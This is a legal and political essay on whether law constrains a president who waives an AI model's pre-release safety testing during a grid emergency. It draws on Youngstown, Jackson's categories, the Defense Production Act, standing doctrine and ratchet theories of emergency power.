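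In 2003–04 Jack Goldsmith ran the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what is lawful, and withdrew a 2002 opinion that had authorized coercive interrogation. In *Power and Constraint* (2012) he described a presidency watched by courts, congressional staff, journalists, human rights groups, government lawyers and inspectors general, who investigate their own agencies. In his account, Bush's counterterrorism programs survived to the extent that the other branches had examined and altered them. Mortenson (2014), in *Law Matters, Even to the Executive*, prefers Goldsmith's account to Posner and Vermeule's because Goldsmith's rests on detailed case studies. Huq adds that many of Goldsmith's watchers depend on law, such as statutes that force disclosure.

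Goldsmith's best evidence would be programs that officials narrowed on legal advice while the president and the public still wanted them. But his examples took months or years, and the test case allows one night. Courts may never see the matter. In Executive Functions' *The Most Dangerous Branch*, a former lawyer in the same office recalled that very little of its work ever reached a judge, because it was secret or nobody had standing to sue.

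"The Goldilocks Executive", Saikrishna Prakash and Michael Ramsey's 2012 review of the book, takes its title from the idea of a presidency that is neither too strong nor too weak. Prakash still thinks the Constitution creates a powerful president but "meaningfully constrains" him. He also defends the unitary executive, the doctrine that the president controls the whole executive branch, as "scarcely terrifying" when properly understood. *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026), on the legal blog Point of Order, calls that defense "nuts". Relevant evidence that law constrains presidents would be a case where a president could have done something, and the public would have accepted it, but he gave it up because it was illegal.

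The debt ceiling dispute of 2011 comes close to a case in which law alone restrained a president. Congress would not raise the limit on federal borrowing, and in July Posner and Vermeule urged President Obama in the *New York Times* to exceed it on his own, arguing that he would have broad political support. Obama said that this was "not how our democracy works" and kept negotiating until Congress agreed to raise the limit. If Posner and Vermeule were right about the politics, only law restrained him, but they may have been wrong. Bradley and Morrison (2013), in *Presidential Power, Historical Practice, and Legal Constraint*, conclude that either legal or political concerns could explain his restraint. They find the Libya campaign just as ambiguous. Obama continued it, but his lawyers argued in public that it was lawful, although a court was unlikely ever to rule on it.

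Part of the disagreement is about words. Mortenson argues that law matters whenever enough people care about obeying it. Posner and Vermeule could count that concern as a political preference, and they would then make the same predictions as their critics. The two sides differ in substance only if presidents ignore legal objections whenever nobody powerful shares them.

### A fast waiver on thin legal cover

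In the test case, the unbound-executive thesis predicts a fast waiver, with a legal justification that lawyers could write in an evening. The president would spend more of the night on how voters, investors and a few companies would react than on the law.

In variant A, the reviewers declare themselves satisfied within hours. Nobody can sue, and the president mainly worries about being blamed if the model fails. Inviting leaders of both parties to a briefing would spread the blame and signal good faith.

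In variant B, the developer wants protection against the state. An order under the DPA might provide some, because the Act shields companies from penalties for complying with an order even if a court later finds the order invalid. It is unclear whether this shield covers a state safety duty, but a willing developer may accept a decent argument that it does. The state's attorney general also answers to voters, and suing a company that has just helped to restore their electricity would be unpopular. If the model makes the blackout worse, a suit would be popular, and the attorney general could bring it under the same statute that failed to stop the waiver.

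Variant C is the hardest for the president, who needs the developer's engineers. The thesis predicts bargaining backed by threats. In 2008 the Treasury wanted banks to accept its rescue money, so it charged below-market interest and avoided taking significant ownership. A president might similarly offer the developer a generous contract, a promise to cover its legal costs and control over how utilities use the model. Seizure would remain possible, but it could frighten the cloud companies and other developers whose help the government also needs. If investors expected more seizures, those companies' share prices would fall the next morning, well before a court could rule or a poll could be completed.

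Schmitt also predicts that the executive will act quickly, but his sovereign acts whether or not anyone approves. Posner and Vermeule's president would hesitate if the public distrusted the developer, or if several companies refused together, even where the law clearly allowed the waiver. They also expect a president to claim a legal basis, even a weak one, because admitting there was none would damage the president's credibility. Schmitt's theory rests on the exception, while they think the same forces operate less strongly in ordinary times. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, without any emergency, which fits their account better than Schmitt's.

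Whether the gate returns after a waiver depends on what people remember. A waiver that visibly saved the grid would make the next one easier to defend, while a visible accident would lead people to demand stricter checks. If nothing visible happened, there would be little political pressure to restore the gate.

### When the public cannot see the model

Public reaction can restrain a president only if people know that a check was skipped and roughly what it was for. With AI models they may know neither, because the federal benchmark and the review's rules are both secret. Londoño (2026) complains in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that after the government's interventions that summer, nobody outside knew what had made certain models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

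Posner and Vermeule expect whistleblowers to find an audience easily. Huq replies that whistleblowers risk prosecution and professional ruin, especially in national security. An engineer who revealed that a model's tests had been skipped might also have to reveal what the model could do, which could help the next attacker.

Secrecy also damages the credibility mechanism. In the example of the logs, a president with good motives lost little by publishing them. But if the logs describe unrepaired weaknesses in the grid, publishing them is dangerous whatever the president's motives. Then *g* rises above *b* and neither kind of president publishes, so voters can no longer learn anything from silence.

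A president could still show the logs to a few opponents with security clearances, or let an independent commission read them and publish its conclusions. Either would preserve some of the political limit, but the president could refuse both. A statute could require such disclosure by a deadline. Posner and Vermeule would expect a president to find a way around the statute, whereas Huq would say it gives opponents something specific to demand.

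## Youngstown: when courts stop emergency control of industry

The best-known American counterexample to the unbound-executive thesis is from 1952, when Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. The owners sued, and Truman returned the mills the day the Supreme Court ruled against him. Lawyers still start with that case when a president claims emergency power over a company.

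### Fifty-five days

The Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) recounts a labor dispute that began late in 1951, during the Korean War, when the steel companies and the steelworkers' union failed to agree on new contracts. President Truman referred the dispute to a federal wage board on 22 December, but the board's report did not settle it. On 4 April 1952 the union called a nationwide strike to begin at 12:01 a.m. on 9 April. On 8 April, a few hours before the strike was due to begin, Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to take possession of the mills and keep them running, because nearly all weapons contained steel.

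Almost nothing changed at the mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to act as operating managers for the United States, and the companies could keep paying dividends. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

In court, Assistant Attorney General Holmes Baldridge relied on the president's inherent powers rather than any statute. According to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Judge David Pine shocked the nation by rejecting that claim. Pine ruled on 29 April and issued an injunction on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended it that day. The government therefore kept the mills while the Supreme Court considered the case, although the justices barred it from changing the workers' terms unless both sides agreed. On 2 June, 55 days after the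 seizure, the justices ruled against Truman by six votes to three, with Chief Justice Fred Vinson writing the dissent, according to Annenberg Classroom. The steelworkers then went on strike for more than seven weeks while the war continued.

Truman's obedience is close to the kind of evidence that would count against Schmitt, since he gave way to a court during an emergency he had declared. Posner and Vermeule can explain it better, because Truman and the war were both unpopular by then, and defying the Court might have hurt him more than a steel shortage. The timing also favors them, because Truman kept the mills for 55 days until the Court ruled. In the test case, a delay like that would let the untested model run for almost eight weeks.

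### Why Truman lost

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, reasoned that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No act covered this seizure. Two statutes let a president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them. One was section 201(b) of the Defense Production Act (DPA), then less than two years old. The government's lawyers called its procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

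Black found no such power in the Constitution either. The president's command of the armed forces did not let him take over private factories at home to prevent a strike, and his duty to execute the laws implied that he did not make them. Black wrote that the Constitution entrusted lawmaking to Congress alone "in both good and bad times". This is the business-as-usual model, which Justice Davis had stated about as firmly in *Milligan*.

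The government also argued that the companies did not need an injunction because they could claim compensation later. Black answered that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for an unlawful taking, and that the damage from government control would be hard to measure. A developer that had to run an untested model could likewise argue that the damage to its reputation would be hard to measure. The developer could not so easily rely on harm to a utility's customers, because that harm would not be its own.

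Five years earlier, in 1947, Congress had rejected an amendment that would have let the government seize businesses in emergencies while it was drafting the Taft-Hartley Act on labor relations. It chose instead mediation, boards of inquiry and, in some cases, temporary injunctions to give both sides time to cool off. If all that failed, workers could strike after a secret vote.

Black mentioned the 1947 vote, but his argument hardly depended on it, since he thought the president could not make law in any case. The vote mattered more to his colleagues. Justice Felix Frankfurter joined Black's opinion but found the subject more complicated and flexible than Black made it sound. Justice Tom Clark thought a president had some inherent power in a grave emergency, but not where Congress had already set a procedure for that kind of crisis. Vinson and the two other dissenters would have let Truman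 keep the mills running until Congress decided what to do. At least four of the nine justices therefore accepted some emergency power that no statute had granted.

The safest reading of *Youngstown* is that a president may not ignore the procedure Congress has set for the crisis. Even that reading depends on treating a rejected amendment as a prohibition, which is risky because legislators vote no for many reasons. Justice Black wrote only that Congress "apparently" feared for collective bargaining, and the members who voted in 1947 could not have considered the Korean War, which began three years later.

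### Jackson's three categories

Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general. Jackson began by admitting that advising a president had probably influenced his views more than conventional legal sources had. He then sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done about them.

- Authorized: Congress has expressly or implicitly approved the act. The president has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate, and a challenger will usually lose.
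- Twilight: Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president must rely on his own authority, which may overlap with that of Congress, and the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
- Opposed: the act conflicts with what Congress has said or implied. The president keeps only those powers that Congress cannot take away, and courts should examine the claim with caution.

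Jackson numbered the categories without naming them, but the phrase "zone of twilight" is his. He put the steel seizure in the opposed category because Congress had passed several laws on seizing property and Truman had followed none of them.

Justice Jackson's scheme is a form of accommodation, since the same order can be lawful or unlawful depending on the statutes around it. But he distrusted emergency powers that an executive could invoke on its own, and pointed to Article 48 of the Weimar constitution, which by his count German governments had used more than 250 times in 13 years. He also doubted how much judges could do, and wrote that only Congress could stop power from slipping through its fingers.

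### When silence counted as consent

In November 1979, after Iranians took American embassy staff hostage in Tehran, President Carter used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to freeze Iranian property in the United States. Dames & Moore, a firm that said Iran owed it about $3.4 million for studies of a nuclear plant site, obtained court orders tying up Iranian assets to secure its claim. The agreement that freed the hostages in January 1981 required the United States to cancel such orders, transfer the assets and send Americans' claims to an international tribunal. The firm sued to block these measures.

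In *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, decided that July, the Supreme Court ruled for the government. IEEPA expressly lets a president "nullify" interests in foreign property, so canceling the court orders fell into Jackson's authorized category. Suspending the firm's claim was harder to justify, because no statute provided for it. William Rehnquist, who had been Jackson's law clerk when the Court decided *Youngstown*, upheld the suspension because presidents had long settled such claims by agreement, Congress had known and not objected, and related statutes showed that Congress accepted broad presidential action. The tribunal also gave the firm another place to pursue its claim.

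Congress was silent in both cases, but its silence helped only Carter. Congress had already refused to authorize seizures like Truman's, while presidents had been making settlements like Carter's for decades. The 1981 case was also urgent, because Iran could have treated the United States as in breach if the United States had not acted by 19 July. Rehnquist stressed that he was deciding as little as possible.

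A lawyer defending an AI waiver would cite *Dames & Moore* to argue that Congress consents by not objecting. But that argument requires an established practice, and presidents have no history of ordering unreleased models into service. The argument would become stronger if several waivers went unchallenged.

### The tariff case

The Court returned to IEEPA in 2026. In early 2025, President Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and used the act to impose tariffs, first on Canada, Mexico and China and then on almost every trading partner. No earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs.

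On 20 February 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the statute. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that none of the nine verbs in the statute's list covers raising revenue. When Congress delegates tariff powers, it uses words such as "duty" and usually limits the amount or duration. The government's reading would also have let presidents tax exports, which the Constitution forbids.

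The majority disagreed about whether it needed the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political significance. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) describes a three-way split. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the doctrine. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented because they found the authorization clear, and Kavanaugh also argued for an exception to the doctrine in foreign affairs.

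Roberts refused to relax the doctrine for emergency statutes. He quoted Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the one Carter declared over the Iran hostage crisis. He was also troubled by the government's position that courts cannot review a declaration of emergency. Without that review, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could stop the president. But only Gorsuch and Barrett joined this part of the opinion, so it does not bind lower courts.

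The Court also did not decide whether trade deficits were really an emergency. In both 1952 and 2026, the justices asked what powers the law gave the president to respond to the danger, without questioning his account of it. The developer's lawyers in variant C would therefore gain little by disputing how bad the attack was and would do better to argue about the statute.

The Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs on 28 May 2025, about eight weeks after Trump announced them worldwide, but the lower courts suspended their own rulings during the appeals, so the government kept collecting them. The final decision came 324 days after the announcement, nearly six times as long as Truman held the mills. Judges may tolerate such delays more easily with tariffs because the government can refund the money.

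### What the Defense Production Act lets a president demand

Truman's lawyers found the DPA's seizure procedure too slow, and Congress soon let it expire. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, the original act granted seven kinds of authority, and in 1953 Congress let four lapse, including the powers to requisition property and settle labor disputes. Titles I, III and VII survived. A president who used the DPA against an AI developer would have to rely mainly on Title I.

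*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains how Title I of the act might apply to AI. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote the article while the Pentagon was threatening to use the act against the company. Title I's priority power would put the government first in line for the same product everyone else buys. Agencies use this power routinely, including for software.

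Under Title I, the president can also require a company to accept a contract it does not want, and can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defense. During the Korean War the government used allocation to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, has found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since, so few courts have interpreted it.

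Title VII lets the government demand information. Biden's 2023 order used it to require reports on training, the protection of model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In the test case, the president could use Title VII to get the unfinished test results, but not to make the model run.

Rozenshtein separates two demands the government might make of a company such as Anthropic. It could ask for the same model without the contract's usage restrictions, or ask the company to retrain the model so that the restrictions are no longer built into it.

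On the first demand, the government would argue that it wants only different terms of sale, since the model's weights and abilities have not changed. The company would answer that the restrictions are part of its product and that it sells no unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause favors the government here, but not decisively.

Forced retraining looks more like an order for a new product. Some agencies believe the DPA lets them order things a company does not normally make. Baker replies that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to grant that power, and the major questions doctrine supports him. The government could argue that the act defines "services" to include developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares the dispute to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate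 judge in New York refused one such request, although the FBI was relying on a weaker statute than the DPA. Whether forced retraining violates free speech is also unsettled, because a company's choices about what its model will say may count as expression.

Variant C falls between these two demands. The order resembles a change of terms because the model's weights already exist and nobody has to build anything. But the developer has never offered the model for sale and does not consider it finished. Federal regulations let a company reject a priority order for "an item not supplied", which might describe an unreleased model. If trusted partners were already using the model, the government could reply that the company supplies it to some customers. An order to adapt the model to the control systems of damaged utilities would be much closer to retraining.

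The right to reject an order is weaker than it sounds, because the Commerce Department can override it, and the secretary could do so the same night.

Rozenshtein expects a company in this position to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days. The steel companies did much the same. Complying has a drawback for an AI developer that they did not face, because its model would be running on the grid while the judge considered the request. If the company refused instead, the government would have to go to court to force it, and the delay would help the company. But refusing risks prosecution. Willful violations of Title I can bring a fine of up to $10,000, which an AI company could ignore, or a year in prison, which might deter its executives.

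### An expiry date in December

The DPA has always had an expiry date, and Congress has recently renewed it for short periods. It lapsed in October and November 2025. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

Congress then renewed the DPA again, for ten weeks. A stopgap spending bill replaced "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The House passed the bill with the DPA extension in it by 370 votes to 48 (ASA, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*), and Trump signed it on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

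In early December 2026, the Defense Production Act (DPA) is still in force but expires within days. Trump invoked it in October to increase oil production, according to *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026). *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) calls it a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention in the economy. Congress could pass another short extension with a single line of text. Lawmakers were discussing a further stopgap bill on 24 November, according to *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026). A separate proposal would extend the DPA by five years and change some of its terms, according to *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

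A lapse would matter in variant C. The law firm Haynes Boone says that agencies cannot issue new contracts with priority ratings or add ratings to existing ones during a lapse, but can arguably still place orders under contracts that already carry a rating. If the grid attack came on 12 December and Congress had not acted, a developer with a rated contract might still have to put the government's orders first, while a developer without one could refuse. The legal shield for companies that comply with DPA orders is permanent, but few orders would remain for it to cover.

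If the DPA lapsed, the president would still have other laws to use. The DPA was out of force from October 1990 to August 1991, including during the fighting in the Gulf War, and the military obtained priority deliveries under other statutes. Those statutes mainly cover supplies for the armed forces, so they would be poorly suited to an AI model for civilian power companies.

### The variants in Jackson's categories

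| What the president does | Likely category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A: ends the federal review early | Twilight | Congress neither required the review nor forbade shortening it |
| B: asks the developer to ignore the state duty | Twilight at best | No federal statute lifts the duty |
| B: issues a DPA order that conflicts with the duty | Authorized, if the act covers the order | A valid federal order overrides conflicting state law |
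| C: orders the developer to supply the existing model | Authorized or twilight | Depends on whether an unreleased model is an existing product |
| C: orders the developer to rebuild it for utilities | Probably twilight | The DPA does not clearly cover new products |
| C: sends agents to seize the servers | Probably opposed | Congress let the DPA's requisition power expire |

In variant A, the president is instructing his own officials about a review he created, so his authority is not very uncertain, even in the zone of twilight. It would be more doubtful if Congress put the review into a statute, because letting a model through early would then conflict with a procedure Congress had laid down. Truman lost his case because of such a conflict.

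Variant B fits Jackson's scheme awkwardly because he compared the president with Congress, and here the rule belongs to a state. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar conflict in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to reopen the cases of certain Mexican prisoners, as the International Court of Justice required, but Texas refused. Using Jackson's categories, the Court held that Bush could not impose this duty on the states without Congress. A telephone call from the president would have even less legal effect on California's AI law than Bush's written memorandum had on Texas.

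In July 2025 the Senate took a step resembling the 1947 refusal when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A state could cite that vote as evidence that Congress wanted such laws to stay in force, which would move a presidential suspension closer to the category of actions Congress opposes. The vote fits this case less closely than the 1947 refusal fit the 1952 seizure, because the Senate rejected a ban lasting years and did not consider suspending one duty for one night.

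The president's lawyers would therefore want a DPA order in variant B even though the developer is willing. The order would give the developer the act's shield against liability and an argument that federal law overrides the state duty.

*Youngstown* supports the prediction that variant C would meet legal friction, though probably not until after the first night. Judge Pine ruled 21 days after the steel seizure. A modern judge might act within a few days, but by then the government might have achieved most of what it wanted. A judge could also copy the interim arrangement of 1952, which let the government keep control but forbade certain changes. For an AI model, that might mean allowing it to run on locked machines and barring any release of the weights until the case ended.

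### The missing plaintiff

Steel companies went to court to get their mills back from the Truman administration, and importers went to court to stop paying Trump's tariffs. In variants A and B, the company that controls the model welcomes the waiver and has no reason to sue.

Anyone else who sues in federal court needs standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. Objecting to unlawful government is not enough, since everyone could do that. A person who lives near a damaged substation and fears that an untested model will make things worse has a stronger claim, but probably not a sufficient one. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance program that they feared would capture their calls. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because they could not show that the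 harm was "certainly impending". They could not learn whether the government was listening, and people outside the federal review likewise may not learn that officials shortened it.

A utility that the model damages would have a clear injury and could sue for compensation, but by then the harm that the waiver allowed would already have happened.

A rival developer is a more promising plaintiff. Courts sometimes accept that a company suffers an injury when the government unlawfully favors a competitor, and a company that waited the full 30 days could argue that it lost customers to one that did not. But it would still have to identify a law that the government broke, and it could not enforce the June 2026 order. The rival may also prefer to ask for its own waiver.

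In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that six members of Congress could not sue over a law merely because it weakened Congress.

The state is the obvious plaintiff in variant B, and it does not need to satisfy the federal rules on standing when it enforces its own statute in its own courts. States can also sue the federal government effectively, as when twelve of them joined five small businesses in the suit that defeated the tariffs. But if the state's attorney general agrees with the president that night, or promises the company not to sue, there is no longer an obvious plaintiff.

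Quiet non-enforcement is the hardest form of waiver to challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of unapproved drugs in lethal injections. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts presumptively cannot review such refusals. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court ruled that two states had no standing to demand more immigration arrests. A federal agency that decided to overlook a skipped AI test could cite both decisions in its defense.

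Trump has already waived a statute this way without a crisis. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that effectively banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. On 20 January, a day after the ban took effect, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he later extended that period several times. The attorney general wrote to the companies that distributed and hosted the app to assure them they had incurred no liability. A later administration could still have sought enormous fines, but most of the companies soon carried on with business. The companies with the clearest legal stake benefited from the waiver.

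Even in variant C, the developer may drop its lawsuit. It can accept a generous contract within hours of objecting, and a settlement ends the case whether or not the tests are finished. *Youngstown* protects the owner's right to refuse government control but gives the public no right to insist that the owner keep refusing.

Legislators can decide in advance who may sue, within limits. Federal courts require plaintiffs to show an injury even when a statute lets any citizen sue. Legislators can work around this by letting a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. The Supreme Court accepted this for fraud cases in 2000, although the executive usually keeps the power to have such suits dismissed. State courts can allow suits that federal courts would reject, because federal standing rules do not bind them. A state could therefore let an independent auditor or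 a group of residents enforce a testing duty. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, so if that official agrees not to sue, nobody else can seek them.

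## The ratchet: why emergency powers might not shrink back

If nobody sues over a waiver, whether the gate returns depends on what officials and legislators do after the crisis. The ratchet is the pessimistic claim that emergency authority expands in a crisis and does not fully contract afterwards. It is named after a toothed wheel with a catch that stops it from turning back. The image slightly overstates the claim, because people who believe in the ratchet usually accept that governments give up much of the power they gain.

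### Growth, incomplete return and a new baseline

Suppose a single number measures an executive's authority, and it would rise by one point a year without a crisis as government takes on more work. Two crises then occur, 20 years apart.

| Year | Moment | Authority with the crises | Authority without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Before the first crisis | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | Height of the first crisis | 160 | 103 |
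| 5 | After the retreat | 125 | 105 |
| 20 | Before the second crisis | 140 | 120 |
| 23 | Height of the second crisis | 200 | 123 |
| 25 | After the retreat | 165 | 125 |

The ratchet combines three claims about these numbers, and each could be true without the next.

- Growth: authority jumps during a crisis, here from 100 to 160.
- Incomplete return: after the crisis, authority stays above the level it would have reached anyway, at 125 instead of 105.
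- New baseline: the gap is still there when the next crisis arrives. The second crisis starts from 140 instead of 120, so the same jump of 60 points ends at 200 instead of 180.

If the extra 20 points had disappeared by year 20, the first crisis would have had a long aftereffect, but there would be no ratchet. Without the right-hand column, someone comparing only years 0 and 5 would attribute all 25 points to the crisis, although five of them would have come anyway.

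In practice, executive authority consists of many powers, and when a crisis ends, some can lapse while others remain. After the Korean War, Congress let the president's power to requisition property lapse but kept his power to prioritize defense contracts.

### Higgs on hidden costs and changed beliefs

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that national crises weakened the traditional barriers to the growth of American government in the twentieth century. He was more interested in the government's power to command people than in its spending. Hiring more soldiers makes a government bigger, but drafting them also widens its authority over people's lives.

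Higgs argued that governments draft soldiers, rather than pay enough to attract volunteers, because commands hide costs. Suppose a government needs a million soldiers and none would volunteer for less than $40,000 a year. If it drafts them at $15,000, the budget shows $15 billion instead of $40 billion, and the soldiers bear the other $25 billion. In an emergency, people want the government to act at once and know little about the alternatives, so officials have the freedom and the motive to choose the method whose cost is harder to see.

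Higgs accepted the familiar explanation that the retreat is incomplete because new agencies acquire staff and clients who resist closing them. But he thought it was insufficient, because it does not explain why courts also change their reading of the Constitution or why voters put up with programs that cost them money.

Higgs attributed the ratchet to ideology. People who live through emergency controls see that elections still take place and churches stay open, so earlier warnings about tyranny look exaggerated. Some of them also benefit from the new system. Officials get better at running the controls, while hardly anyone learns how to manage without them. Higgs compared this to a firm that relies on machines and so mostly discovers ways to improve machines. Government can therefore formally shrink after a crisis while people remain more willing to accept the same powers next time.

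This is plausible but hard to test. Higgs admitted that ideology, like technical progress, tends to be measured as whatever other causes fail to explain. He proposed looking for it in the changing language of opinion leaders. He also acknowledged that a crisis could provoke a backlash against government, and left it to historians to find out which effect was stronger.

### Gross on how people get used to emergency powers

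Gross's explanation is more about law. He argued that measures people first regard as exceptional come to seem normal, and people then judge the next proposal against them. Suppose police may hold a suspect for two days, and after a bombing the legislature raises the limit to seven. When a minister later asks for 14 days, opponents argue about doubling the limit, although 14 days is seven times the original.

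Gross also compared emergency powers to a medicine that a patient takes so often that the old dose stops bringing relief. Similarly, after each new attack a government feels it must do something stronger than last time, even if its existing powers were adequate. This would explain why the response to each crisis might go further than the last. The failure of powers to shrink back fully after one crisis would not, by itself, require a stronger response to the next.

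Court precedents and new agencies can keep emergency powers in use after the emergency ends. When a court upholds a wartime measure, later governments can cite the ruling for other purposes. Justice Jackson, dissenting in Korematsu v. United States (1944), compared such a ruling to "a loaded weapon" for this reason. A new agency keeps its staff, files and working methods after the emergency, and it is likely to find further uses for them.

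### The missing mechanism

In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) argue against treating the ratchet as a reason for judges to be strict in a crisis. They object that the theory doesn't explain why executive power could rise but not fall. Voters who grant a power when they are afraid can presumably withdraw it once the fear passes. People who expected a power to outlast the emergency would also have reason to refuse it or insist on an expiry date.

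Posner and Vermeule accept that the executive has grown stronger over time, but they think technology and population change are likelier causes than repeated emergencies. If they are right, most of the growth belongs in the right-hand column of the table above. They add that individual rights have expanded too, which counts against the view that each crisis leaves less liberty than the last. They are equally skeptical of an optimistic ratchet, in which every emergency leaves liberties better protected.

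American history gives some support to those who doubt the ratchet. *Milligan* restored civilian trials after the Civil War, and Congress repealed the Sedition Act of 1918 within three years. The American Interest's *War Stories* (2006) notes that the government detained more than 120,000 Japanese Americans in the Second World War but fewer than 5,000 people after the attacks of 2001. That counts against the claim that the government must go further in each crisis than in the last. But detention is only one kind of emergency power, and a government that can monitor communications may have less need to detain people in bulk.

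Some supporters of Posner and Vermeule overstate the point. *Executive Action*, a Washington Examiner review of their work, asserts that restrictions have never outlasted emergencies. That claim is hard to reconcile with the export controls that presidents maintained for 17 years by renewing an emergency declaration.

Defenders of the ratchet can also find a mechanism in Posner and Vermeule's own later writing. In *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies*, Tushnet (2004) argued that a crisis can teach people about a danger or loosen the political constraints on leaders who already wanted a policy. Posner and Vermeule agreed in their reply, *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004), and emphasized the benefits. They credited the Civil War with emancipation and the Great Depression with social security and the administrative state.

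The reply suggests why these changes lasted. If the status quo is hard to change in normal times and easier to change in a crisis, then a measure passed in a crisis is hard to remove afterward, even if everyone acts rationally. This inertia protects new rights as well as new powers, so it doesn't explain why executive power in particular would grow. For that, defenders can cite Vermeule (2008), who grants that executives usually receive more authority in emergencies. Together, the two points would explain why executive power grows in a crisis and doesn't fully shrink back.

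The presidential veto strengthens this inertia. When every member votes, Congress can delegate a power with 218 votes in the House, 51 in the Senate and the president's signature. If a later president vetoes a repeal, Congress needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override the veto. An expiry date reverses the advantage, because supporters of the power must then win a vote to keep it, as they do each time the Defense Production Act (DPA) comes up for renewal.

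Posner and Vermeule reasonably reply that a power may survive because the crisis taught people that they needed it. Airlines kept reinforced cockpit doors after 2001, and few people would call that a failure to return to normal. Vermeule's test is whether the executive gets more authority than rational legislators would give it, and a power's persistence alone does not show whether this has happened. The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about how much of the surviving authority people would choose again if they started afresh.

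### How a waived gate could stay waived

After a crisis, the president may keep the power to let AI models skip a release gate, or the government may keep the power to hold models back.

Suppose the model in the test case goes to work on the grid that night. Within two months, 40 utilities have rebuilt their intrusion monitoring around it, the developer has signed three-year contracts to support them, and the military has connected it to its bases' networks. The testers then finish and report a moderate problem. Keeping the gate now means switching off a system that people rely on, when on the first night it would have meant delaying a new tool. The utilities, the developer and the military all have reason to argue against switching it off.

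*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) makes a related argument about AI rules in general. It argues that governance often arrives after design choices have had system-wide effects that later legal controls can hardly undo. The paper is not about emergency waivers, and there is little direct evidence on those because governments have had few release gates to waive.

Operation Warp Speed is a closer parallel. This American program joined six private developers with seven government bodies to speed up a Covid-19 vaccine. In a study that Hall and Yonk (2025) introduce in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, Elisha Denkyirah and Raymond March find that the partnerships, and federal funding for production, outlasted the emergency. An AI developer that rescues the grid might form a similar relationship with the government, and officials who depend on a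 supplier are less able to make it wait for tests.

Dependence on one exempted model does not automatically exempt the next, and the gate is restored only if the next model has to pass it. The exemption could spread through updates. A developer might describe version 2 as an improvement to a system already in service, and the utilities might want it immediately to fix faults in version 1. Rival developers would then ask why only they must wait 30 days.

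### How a review could become a license

The opposite worry helped to stop the executive order on federal review, which Trump had planned to sign on 21 May 2026. Several AI companies were sending executives to the signing. *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) reported that he called it off hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he did not want to put that lead at risk (Fortune, 2026).

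David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose voluntary testing. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), citing Politico, says Sacks later told Trump he feared that voluntary vetting could work as a license in practice and slow releases, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory.

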